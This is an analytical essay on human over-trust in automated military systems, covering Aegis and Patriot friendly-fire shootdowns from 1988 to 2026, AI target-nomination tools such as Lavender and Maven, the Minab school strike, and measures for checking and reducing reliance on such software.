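Two services are a very small sample. The Army and Navy differ in crew size, threats, missions, career paths and the ability to send an aircraft for a closer look, and any of these could account for a difference in accidents. It isn't even clear that either service has a better record. Patriot missiles killed three allied aircrew in 2003, while one Aegis ship killed 290 civilians and another shot down an American jet in 2024. Nobody has published how many friendly and civilian aircraft each system tracked in similar conditions, so these totals can't be used to rank the services. The comparison does show that an armed service has considerable choice in how it uses this kind of machine.

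### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking neutral merchant ships. It was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the airliner appeared, they decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

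The Navy's investigation, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. According to Ding's summary, the system showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported it descending towards the ship, as an attacker might. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. If so, the crew disregarded a correct label. If Aegis only displayed correct altitudes, the crew misread numbers from which they had to work out for themselves what the aircraft was, which is an easier mistake to make.

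The Navy and Congress pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a certain event unconsciously ignore or reinterpret whatever does not fit it. The crew had good reasons to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. After the Stark, any captain in those waters knew what a missed threat could do and would probably have required less evidence before firing.

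Expecting an attack was not in itself a mistake, but an expectation becomes a problem when it also changes how a crew read new evidence. As an invented example, suppose the warnings make an unknown aircraft equally likely to be an attacker or an airliner, and a steady climb is ten times as likely from an airliner. A crew who read the altitude correctly should put the chance of an attack at 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If they expect a descent and honestly misread the climb as one, and a descent is ten times as likely from an attacker, they will put the chance at 10 in 11, or about 91 per cent. They have counted the warnings twice, once as a reason for suspicion and again in misreading the altitude.

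Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against automation, which would make it an example of under-trust, but there is little sign that the crew doubted Aegis. They seem to have believed they were reporting what it showed. The description better fits the tactical officer responsible for directing the ship's weapons. Newsweek found that he was uncomfortable with computers, and a colleague said he used his screen as a place for sticky notes.

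### Whether the display was to blame

Ding replies that the Aegis display made such a misreading likely. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, argued unsuccessfully for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He was one of the few people on the project with experience of earlier systems of this kind, having served on ships that used them in the Vietnam War.

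Without the indicator, an operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. For example, if the altitude was 8,000 feet and then 9,000 feet 30 seconds later, the aircraft was climbing at 2,000 feet a minute. The arithmetic is simple, but the crew had to do it in their heads, on paper or on a calculator during a battle.

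The Navy had little chance to notice the problem early. Jaffe recalls that RCA wrote the software requirements, sent them to the Navy and then had one meeting of a few hours about them. Later sea tests were also undemanding. Congressional auditors, who conducted their interviews before the shootdown and published their review three weeks after it, found that crews could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of the threats. Because the crews knew an attack was coming, the tests gave them no practice in recognising an airliner.

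One of two more direct explanations for the false descent is that an operator may have read out the aircraft's range instead of its altitude. The range of an approaching aircraft falls steadily, so the numbers would have sounded like a dive.

Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed the other explanation, which involves the numbers that ships use to refer to tracks. The Vincennes was following the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby American ship, USS Sides, had entered it as 4131. The Aegis computer may have recognised these as one aircraft and kept 4131. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on the Vincennes asked what 4474 was doing, the correct answer was that it was descending. The crew received no alert that the number now belonged to a different aircraft.

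Either mistake would produce a false descent even in a crew with no expectations, which weakens the Navy's psychological explanation. Later studies that Ding cites also attribute the error more to information overload and awkward displays than to a collective bias. But these explanations account better for the first wrong report than for the failure to correct it. The correct altitude remained in the system, several crew members reported a descent, and nobody corrected them. Expectation is the most likely reason, since the wrong report fitted the attack the crew feared, and it was probably the main cause. A climb indicator might still have saved the airliner, because the crew would have found it harder to keep believing in a descent if a display had shown the climb.

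Over-trust requires the machine to have been wrong, so the case does not qualify if Aegis gave correct data that the crew misread. Only Dotterway's version comes close. In that version, the computer failed to flag a change, and the crew trusted that a track number still referred to the same aircraft. They could have discovered the error by checking the position of track 4474, which should have been far from the aircraft approaching them. Even then, they would have over-trusted how the system assigned track numbers rather than how it identified hostile aircraft.

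In the simpler version of events, more scepticism about the computer would not have helped and might have made things worse. A crew needs to check the machine's labels against other evidence, and also to check its own beliefs against what the machine shows. Training that teaches only distrust of automation would not address the Vincennes error.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Thirty-six years later another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18, a mistake closer to Patriot's. The cruiser was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had arrived in the Middle East on 14 December 2024 to help protect shipping from Houthi forces in Yemen. According to *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, the shootdown came seven days after the ships entered the Red Sea and hours after their first strikes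 on Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected.

The carrier's jets were returning from the strikes when the Gettysburg mistook one for an incoming missile and launched two SM-2 interceptors, The Washington Times (2025) reports. One destroyed an F/A-18F. FlightGlobal's *US Navy Super Hornet shot down over Red Sea* records that both crew members ejected and one had minor injuries. The other interceptor passed within a few feet of a second jet, according to an account on Ubirata Online, a Brazilian news site. A Navy helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators there was no warning before the shot. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw the danger too late to use it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

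The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions. The public findings describe failures on the ship and in the strike group around it:

- **Equipment.** Some identification functions had failed, and the people on watch did not know which ones still worked. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* adds that reports of these faults did not give decision-makers a clear picture, and that the crew relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.
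- **Radar coverage.** The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage shortly beforehand so that a helicopter could land.
- **Joint training.** The Navy's summary, published by Seawaves, found too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with the rest of the group, and a lack of cohesion across it.
- **Backup.** The same summary found a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. The Navy uses this term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.
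- **Fatigue.** Investigators thought it may have played a role, a much weaker finding than the others.

The system was at least partly at fault, because it should have helped mark the returning jets as friendly and apparently did not. Public accounts do not establish whether Aegis labelled the jets as missiles or the crew concluded this from incomplete information.

Others in the strike group also had plenty of evidence against the missile theory. The carrier's crew had launched the jets and expected them back, and an E-2D Hawkeye, an airborne radar aircraft, was overhead. It is less certain how much of this information the cruiser's crew could get in time, because the faults that hid the jets' identity may also have affected the ship's links to other units. But the return of a carrier's aircraft from a strike is predictable, and the cruiser's crew could have prepared for it before any track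 looked threatening.

According to Particle.news' *Navy Reports Fault Training, Maintenance and Leadership in USS Truman Mishaps*, investigators judged the commanding officer's decision to fire neither reasonable nor prudent, and cited overreliance on systems, poor training and weak backup. If that summary is accurate, the Gettysburg is the clearest case of over-trust among the recent shootdowns. It also counts against the claim that the Navy's preference for human judgement protects its crews, because a person made the decision, in a service with large watch teams and manuals that warn about faulty IFF, and still relied too much on the display.

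The Army's Patriot crews had learned to trust their system from instructors and doctrine, whereas the crew of the Gettysburg seem to have trusted theirs partly because nobody had told them clearly what was broken. The Army lost its test findings about misclassified tracks over years, while the cruiser's fault reports failed to get through during a single deployment. In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire thought the machine was more reliable than others in the organisation had reason to believe.

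The weak backup also matters for the argument about crew size because, as with Skitka's pairs of students, extra people do not automatically catch more errors. On a cruiser, they must also be willing to contradict the captain.

The two aircraft that Patriot destroyed in 2003 were also returning from missions. Returning aircraft, like incoming missiles, fly towards the places that air defences protect. They are often descending, and sometimes have damaged or faulty equipment. Air-defence crews will therefore see some of their most misleading tracks just after their own side has attacked, when they have most reason to expect retaliation.

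### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six aircrew ejected safely. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that could mean either a ground battery or a fighter. Early rumours were that a ground system such as Patriot had shot them down.

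The evidence strongly suggests that a fighter shot down the F-15s. People familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal had three sources for the same conclusion, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. One jet had lost both tail fins. All six aircrew survived, which a former Air Force pilot took as a sign that the missiles were small, heat-seeking and fired from behind.

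TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes unauthenticated video that appears to show the two types of aircraft close together. The military had not publicly confirmed the fighter's role. In December, the Associated Press's *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast* (2026) still referred to Kuwaiti air defences, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists the cause only as friendly fire over Kuwait.

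If a fighter pilot fired at close range, the case is weak evidence of over-trust in automated weapons. A pilot would normally send an IFF query and, if there was no friendly reply, go and look at the other aircraft. It is unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, but either way the most important evidence that the jets were friendly would have been the sight of them.

The F/A-18's computer gives a "shoot" cue for a heat-seeking missile when the target is within the missile's reach, but the cue does not identify whose aircraft it is. An accidental launch could explain one loss, but a former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that it could not explain three. He thought a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see, but he found even this barely plausible.

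The expectation of hostile aircraft would have been strong that morning, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before and Iranian aircraft were a real threat in the region. Pilots have also made such errors after seeing the target. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Kuwaiti case remains unexplained, so it should not count for or against the account of Patriot. An early rumour blamed a ground battery, and if it had not been corrected, people might easily have counted the case as another Patriot failure.

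### The F-16 near Hormuz

Even less is known about an American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, following Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces. According to the Associated Press, Central Command said two days later that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft and was in good condition. The statement did not make clear whether anything had hit the jet. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) attributes the finding of friendly fire to a preliminary investigation.

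The Pentagon announced the same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term covers any engagement of American or allied forces by their own side, so it does not indicate whether a person or a computer misidentified the F-16. The official statements also do not describe the other aircraft's sensors, weapon or orders, so it is too early to judge whether over-trust played a part.

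A US official did describe conditions in which such mistakes are likely. The official told CNN, in remarks quoted by The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*, that near misses between friendly forces have been common in the strait because aircraft defending ships have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are chasing. If that happened here, part of the difficulty was telling a target from its pursuer, which would be hard even for a careful pilot with good equipment.

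### The cases side by side

The table below, like the Army Research Laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns, leaves out crews who held fire in similar conditions, so it cannot show how much each organisational failure raised the chance of a mistake.

The findings also depend on where investigators looked. Ding counted more than 70 references to the Vincennes's captain in the 153-page official report and none to RCA, the company that developed the system. He argues that boards staffed by military operators tend to avoid examining senior officials' purchasing decisions. An empty cell in the last column therefore means that no public finding exists, and is not evidence that the organisation did nothing wrong.

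| Case | What the machine indicated | Contrary evidence within reach | Organisational factors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, shot down by USS Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft; accounts differ on whether Aegis also identified it as civilian | The altitude readings themselves | Little user involvement in the display's design; unrealistic testing; operators with little experience of Aegis under stress |
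| RAF Tornado, shot down by Patriot, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | Little: IFF gave no reply and the link to headquarters was poor, though waiting might have corrected the label | Broad classification criteria; weak rules of engagement; training to trust the system; missing communications equipment |
| US Navy F/A-18, shot down by Patriot, 2003 | A ballistic missile, reported by two batteries | Flight data, though interference may have made these misleading too | Automatic mode left on after the Tornado loss; drill-based training; inexperienced people in key posts |
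| US Navy F/A-18F, shot down by USS Gettysburg, 2024 | An incomplete picture from partly failed identification functions; the computer's own label is not public | The expected return of the carrier's jets; possibly information from the carrier and the Hawkeye | Limited joint training; poor reporting of faults; weak backup; poor cohesion; possibly fatigue |
| Three US F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not public; probably a fighter pilot's decision | The aircraft's appearance at close range; possibly IFF | |
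| US F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | Not public | Not public | |

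## Software that recommends targets

The crews in those shootdowns had seconds or minutes to decide, because something seemed to be flying towards them. Armed forces also use software to find targets for their own attacks, such as buildings, missile launchers and individual people. IEMed (2025), a research institute for the Mediterranean region, classes these programs as decision-support systems for analysts and commanders. The software ranks or nominates targets, and people then have minutes, hours or sometimes days to check each one. A few targets are urgent, such as a mobile launcher about to fire. Any haste in checking the others comes from the organisation's deadlines, quotas or staff shortages.

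### From data to strike

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, describes the traditional American sequence. A proposed target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe a similar process of their own, in which an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

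| Stage | What happens | How a person can still disagree | What can make the check worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensors and analysts fill databases with images, intercepts and earlier judgements | Correct the entry | The correction never reaches the database that the software uses |
| Nomination | The software picks out or ranks objects or people | Raise the threshold or discard the nomination | Nobody can tell why the target scored highly |
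| Review | An analyst examines the nomination | Go back to the raw intelligence and reject the target | Too little time, or no requirement to look |
| Approval | Lawyers, planners and a commander weigh military value against harm to civilians | Refuse, delay or ask for new images | The file does not show which claims came from software |
| Strike | A crew launches the weapon | Call off the attack if something looks wrong | A cruise missile crew never sees the target |

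A former senior Israeli officer said in an article carried by the NZ Herald that reports to the military's leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI. A commander reading such a report cannot know which findings to double-check. Two former military leaders also described an internal audit that found some of the Arabic-language programs misunderstood slang.

### Haste without an incoming missile

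Suppose *R* reviewers each work *H* minutes a day and the software nominates *N* targets a day. If they review everything, the average time for each target is

***R* × *H* ÷ *N***

If the number of nominations doubles and the reviewers' total hours stay the same, they have half as much time for each nomination. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Ten reviewers each work eight hours a day, or 4,800 minutes in total. A proper check takes 30 minutes, so they can make 160 a day. One nomination in ten is wrong, and a proper check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewers approve any nomination they have no time to check.

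| Nominations a day | Average time for each | Share that can get a proper check | Wrong nominations | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 minutes | 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 200 | 24 minutes | 80% | 20 | About 7 |
| 400 | 12 minutes | 40% | 40 | About 27 |
| 800 | 6 minutes | 20% | 80 | About 67 |

Eight times as many nominations lead to more than 30 times as many wrongful approvals, even though neither the software nor the reviewers become less accurate. Most of these errors come from approving unchecked targets. If the reviewers left those targets on the list until they could check them, they would approve only about three wrong ones a day, however many the software produced. Targeting staff can usually wait to check a building, unlike a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile.

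Software can speed up nomination, however, and still leave analysts more time to check each target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that rate, an analyst who spent ten hours on a target would analyse the data for about 18 minutes. If software did all the collecting, the analyst could handle ten targets in the same ten hours and spend an hour analysing each. Analysis time per target would fall below 18 minutes only if the analyst had to handle more than 33 targets in those ten hours.

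According to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, Israel's Habsora system, which suggests buildings to attack, generated up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts had identified about 50 a year. At 100 targets a day, a team that once had about a week for each target would have less than five minutes, assuming an eight-hour day and no extra staff.

### Lavender

The best-documented allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, an Israeli program used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Almost everything public about how officers used it comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for *'Lavender'*, his April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine. He reports that the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely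 they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

By the officers' account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people about two weeks into the war and found that the program was right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then approved its general use. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the program had marked someone. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Another, whom Abraham calls B., described constant pressure from above: "Bring us more targets." He said that on days when too few people scored highly enough, they lowered the threshold for attack.

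An error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, but the sample tested accuracy at only one threshold, so its error rate may not hold for the whole list. Lowering the threshold adds the people against whom the evidence is weakest. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20,000 people pass the first threshold, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and that a lower one adds 17,000, of whom 40 per cent are wrong. The overall error rate rises to about 24 per cent, while officers may still believe it is 10. B. said that under broader definitions the program began to mark police and civil defence workers. A 20-second check that the target was male would have caught few of these mistakes, because a civil defence worker whose phone calls resemble a militant's is usually a man too.

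If this testimony is accurate, the officers knew that the program made errors, unlike Patriot crews, who seem to have been mistaken about their system. One officer said that "mistakes were treated statistically", and another thought it was not worth spending an officer's time checking a junior militant. B. trusted the program more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort judgement, which is a reason to let software make the first selection but does not justify skipping the check that follows. The alleged policy looks more like a very low threshold for firing than like automation bias. It would still count as over-trust by the commanders, because they relied on the program alone when they had better evidence and could have had someone read it.

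They could probably have found time to spend half an hour on each of 37,000 people, which would have taken 100 officers about 23 eight-hour days. That would still have been a much lighter check than the lengthy pre-war procedure the officers described.

The Israeli military rejects the allegations. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. In a longer account, it says that a person's presence in the database can never be the sole basis for an attack, that analysts must examine the evidence independently, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm of each strike separately.

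The two accounts of the review process could both be true, since the military describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of a war. The accounts do conflict over what the software does, and the military's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military data science centre. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said that people make the decisions. The lecture is good evidence that such a tool existed, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the results.

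The Guardian's own report, which Ynetnews summarised, adds little independent support for the testimony. It seems to draw on the same six officers, and it includes a nearly identical remark about everyone having lost people on 7 October. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding concerns the tools, not the officers' review of targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The military acknowledges that it uses Lavender to organise intelligence on militants, but only testimony supports the claims about the 20-second reviews, the accepted error rate and the lack of checks.

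### Maven in the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS, the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures, and people confirm or reject the labels. The program then proposes aircraft or weapons for the attack, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, let analysts ask the system questions in ordinary English.

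US forces struck more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives Central Command's total as more than 13,000 by 9 April, an average of about 320 a day.

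Published staffing figures are weaker evidence. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, but the exercises measured output, and CSIS gives no count of wrong nominations. According to an opinion column in Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026. Even working 12 hours a day without a break, that person would have about ten minutes for each target. Palantir sells the software, and the claim presumably leaves out the later reviews.

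*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose weapons. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that its exact use is unclear. None of this shows that reviewers accepted bad nominations. Analysts had been studying possible targets in Iran for years, and a staff can strike quickly from a list that it has already taken time to check.

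### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and a picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. The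 Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This seems inconsistent with the 2018 picture, unless the military's images were older or less clear.

The rest of this account comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. They said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. The Minab site went into Maven with its old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for that day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

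Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no one on it reviewed the site. Such reviews were not required but had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

On this account, the strike meets the three conditions for over-trust. Maven listed a school as a military target, anyone could buy pictures that contradicted the label, and the people approving the strike did not use them. Any staff who assumed the intelligence was sound because Maven raised no warning made an error of omission. But the bad entry was years old, and human reviewers had missed it repeatedly before the war. A rushed staff working from paper lists might have hit the same building, although Maven may have given staff an added reason not to check.

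Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with the officials' criticism, which concerns what users expected of the software. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The function partly meets the staff's earlier expectation, which could make them even readier to trust a target that Maven has not flagged. Whether that trust is justified depends on how many bad entries the function misses.

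UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until that report appears, outsiders cannot judge how much reliance on Maven mattered compared with the old data, the deadline and the staff cuts.

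### Which of Patriot's causes carry over

Patriot crews went to war without knowing about the test findings on misclassified tracks, and Central Command's planners did not know about the analyst's 2019 remark. In both cases, someone in the organisation had noticed a problem, but the information did not reach the people choosing targets. No one took clear responsibility for checking, either. The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, while some staff at Central Command assumed that the software would make up for errors in the data.

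Trust based on past success may have played a part in Gaza, where B. said of Lavender, "It has proven itself." Pressure for speed is the cause that most clearly applies here too, although it came from superiors rather than from a missile's flight time. It is therefore easier to remedy, because a general can extend a deadline. The wish to protect oneself could push a Patriot crew towards firing, but it hardly applies in an office far from the target.

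There is little public evidence on whether drill-based training or frequent rotation affected the people using Lavender or Maven. The staffing cuts at Central Command removed nearly all of one kind of reviewer, whereas the Army had kept its Patriot crew positions filled, but often with inexperienced people.

Mistakes are also harder to discover. When Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft, its own side soon found out. An army that bombs a house because a program wrongly marked a man as a militant may never discover the error, especially if it counts everyone on the list as a militant. IEMed lists a lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns about Israeli targeting. Without them, an army can record a wrong nomination as a success, much as happened in 1991 with a Patriot launch at a target that did not exist.

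### What override records would show

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that it was still unclear whether analysts could truly assess the recommendations they received from AI in the Iran war. The military's own files could provide much of the answer. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of nominations that reviewers reject. It sets an upper limit on how many errors they catch. If 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and reviewers reject 2 per cent, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every rejection is correct. A high rate is less informative, because reviewers may be rejecting good nominations and passing bad ones.

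Good software should seldom need overruling, so a low override rate does not prove over-trust. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick during launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer is then more reliable than even an elite pilot. Kahn argues that merely putting a person in front of a machine is not a safeguard.

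Changes in the override rate would be more informative than its level. When commanders lower the threshold for nominations, the evidence for the added targets is weaker, so careful reviewers should override a larger share. If the rate stays the same, they are probably not examining the evidence closely. If the number of nominations doubles, their quality stays the same and the override rate halves, reviewers probably don't have enough time to check them.

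To make these comparisons, an army would have to record several things about each nomination:

- the software's score and the threshold in force that day
- the reviewer's own judgement before seeing the score, as experimenters recorded with cadets and the public
- which sources the reviewer opened, and for how long
- the decision and the reason for it
- what the army later learned about the target

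Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) proposes unalterable logs of sensor data and model inputs. These would help investigators work out why the software was wrong, but not whether anyone checked its recommendations. Even a complete record of the targets that reviewers rejected would not reveal the most important errors, which are among the targets they approved. To find these errors, a separate team would have to re-examine a random sample of approved targets, with enough time to go back to the raw intelligence.

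## What has been tried to reduce over-trust

The armed forces began changing Patriot during the invasion. Over the following years they changed who could order a launch, the conditions for the software to fire, and how crews trained. Governments have also written rules on human judgement for automated weapons in general. Most of these remedies require time, people or money, and few have been fairly tested.

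### Changes to Patriot's controls

The quickest remedy was to take the decision to fire away from the batteries. After the F/A-18 loss, each shot needed approval from an Air Force controller, and Hawley reports that similar restrictions still applied in 2017. A controller usually knows more than a battery does about where friendly aircraft are, so this should prevent some shots at them. It helps less with a false missile track if the controller's only information about it comes from Patriot. Waiting for approval also causes delay, which matters most against ballistic missiles. Neither the benefit nor the harm from delay was tested in the rest of the war. Requiring outside approval only for other kinds of target would reduce the problem of delay, but it would not have covered the F/A-18, which the system misclassified as a ballistic missile.

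Some units also kept their launchers on standby, as commanders had ordered before the F/A-18 was lost. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley calls this a poor way to prevent automatic launches and describes a feature called Weapon Safe that the Army added to do the job better. With Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track.

In automatic mode, readying a launcher lets the computer fire at any eligible target, whereas under Weapon Safe the crew consents to firing at a particular track. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss is right, the tactical director could have readied the launchers under Weapon Safe without causing a launch. The feature would have been less likely to save the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it believed the label and would probably have consented. Weapon Safe also slows the defence when many missiles arrive at once, so commanders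 have a reason to switch it off in the heaviest attacks.

The Army also tried adding people. Its Fire Coordination Center was an enlarged command post within the Patriot battalion, similar in concept to the room from which officers fight an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the small crews in the battery and battalion shelters. Hawley set two conditions in 2007. The centre had to give its staff a better grasp of the air battle, and do so quickly enough for missile defence. These conditions conflict, because each extra person adds knowledge but also adds to the time spent talking.

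### The software test of 2006

The Fire Coordination Center was tested in 2006, during an operational test of a software version called Post-Deployment Build 6. The Army had written this version largely to correct faults that contributed to the shootdowns. Hawley's team, which had recommended stronger human control, evaluated human performance in the test.

The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance objectives. According to Hawley, trainers cared more about holding the events than about what people could do afterwards, and they neglected the air battle, which was the unit's main task in the test. He also found the standards too low, the methods unsuitable and the feedback poor.

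During the test, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft. The conditions that lead to such mistakes were also common, including dropped or wrongly matched tracks and breaks in the network. Hawley calls all this "all-too-frequent" but gives no count, so outsiders cannot compare the rate with that of earlier tests.

Test planners often work around badly prepared crews by restricting or scripting events, and Hawley saw a great deal of this in 2006. Scripting hides over-trust especially well because a crew who know roughly what is coming can respond correctly without examining the track. Hawley later observed that in Patriot tests, incidents like those of 2003 were most likely when events went off script.

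Because the crews were so poorly prepared, the test could not show whether the Fire Coordination Center was a good idea.

The Army evaluators' one clear conclusion was that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Yet the request for a conditional release, a provisional approval to issue the software to units, described the system as sound and mostly omitted the problems with crews and training. Hawley writes that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support the release and was promised that fixes would follow.

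He was not neutral, since the test was partly a trial of his own recommendations, but other officials agreed with him about the training. By early 2011, J. Michael Gilmore, the head of the Pentagon's testing office, had reported after a more recent test that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard called for. Three years after the shootdowns, the Army had again found a weakness in how crews and software worked together and again treated it as something to fix after release.

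### Training crews to question the system

By 2017, Hawley writes, Patriot training had come to include incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. He thinks the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. In the Berlin experiments, students who had seen an aid fail checked it more carefully, which gives some reason to expect the new training to help. But the students mostly learned to doubt the particular function they had seen fail, and Hawley does not report how often crews now catch a wrong classification.

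His team had wanted a more thorough reform and tried it with soldiers from an operational unit. Patriot crews normally practised on simulators built into their own equipment, then went to a special facility that linked every part of the chain of command. Staff there often had to give crews remedial lessons before starting the advanced training. The team and the Air Defense School tried to add the missing intermediate stage. They provided separate training equipment, prototype lessons and expert soldiers as instructors, and built the course around deliberate practice instead of drills or free play.

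The trial was meant to show what such training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would receive it. Hawley reports positive results on all three counts in Armed Forces Journal. He gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, and the team was evaluating a course it had designed itself. The trial is good evidence that a Patriot unit can train this way, but weak evidence that the training prevents wrongful shots.

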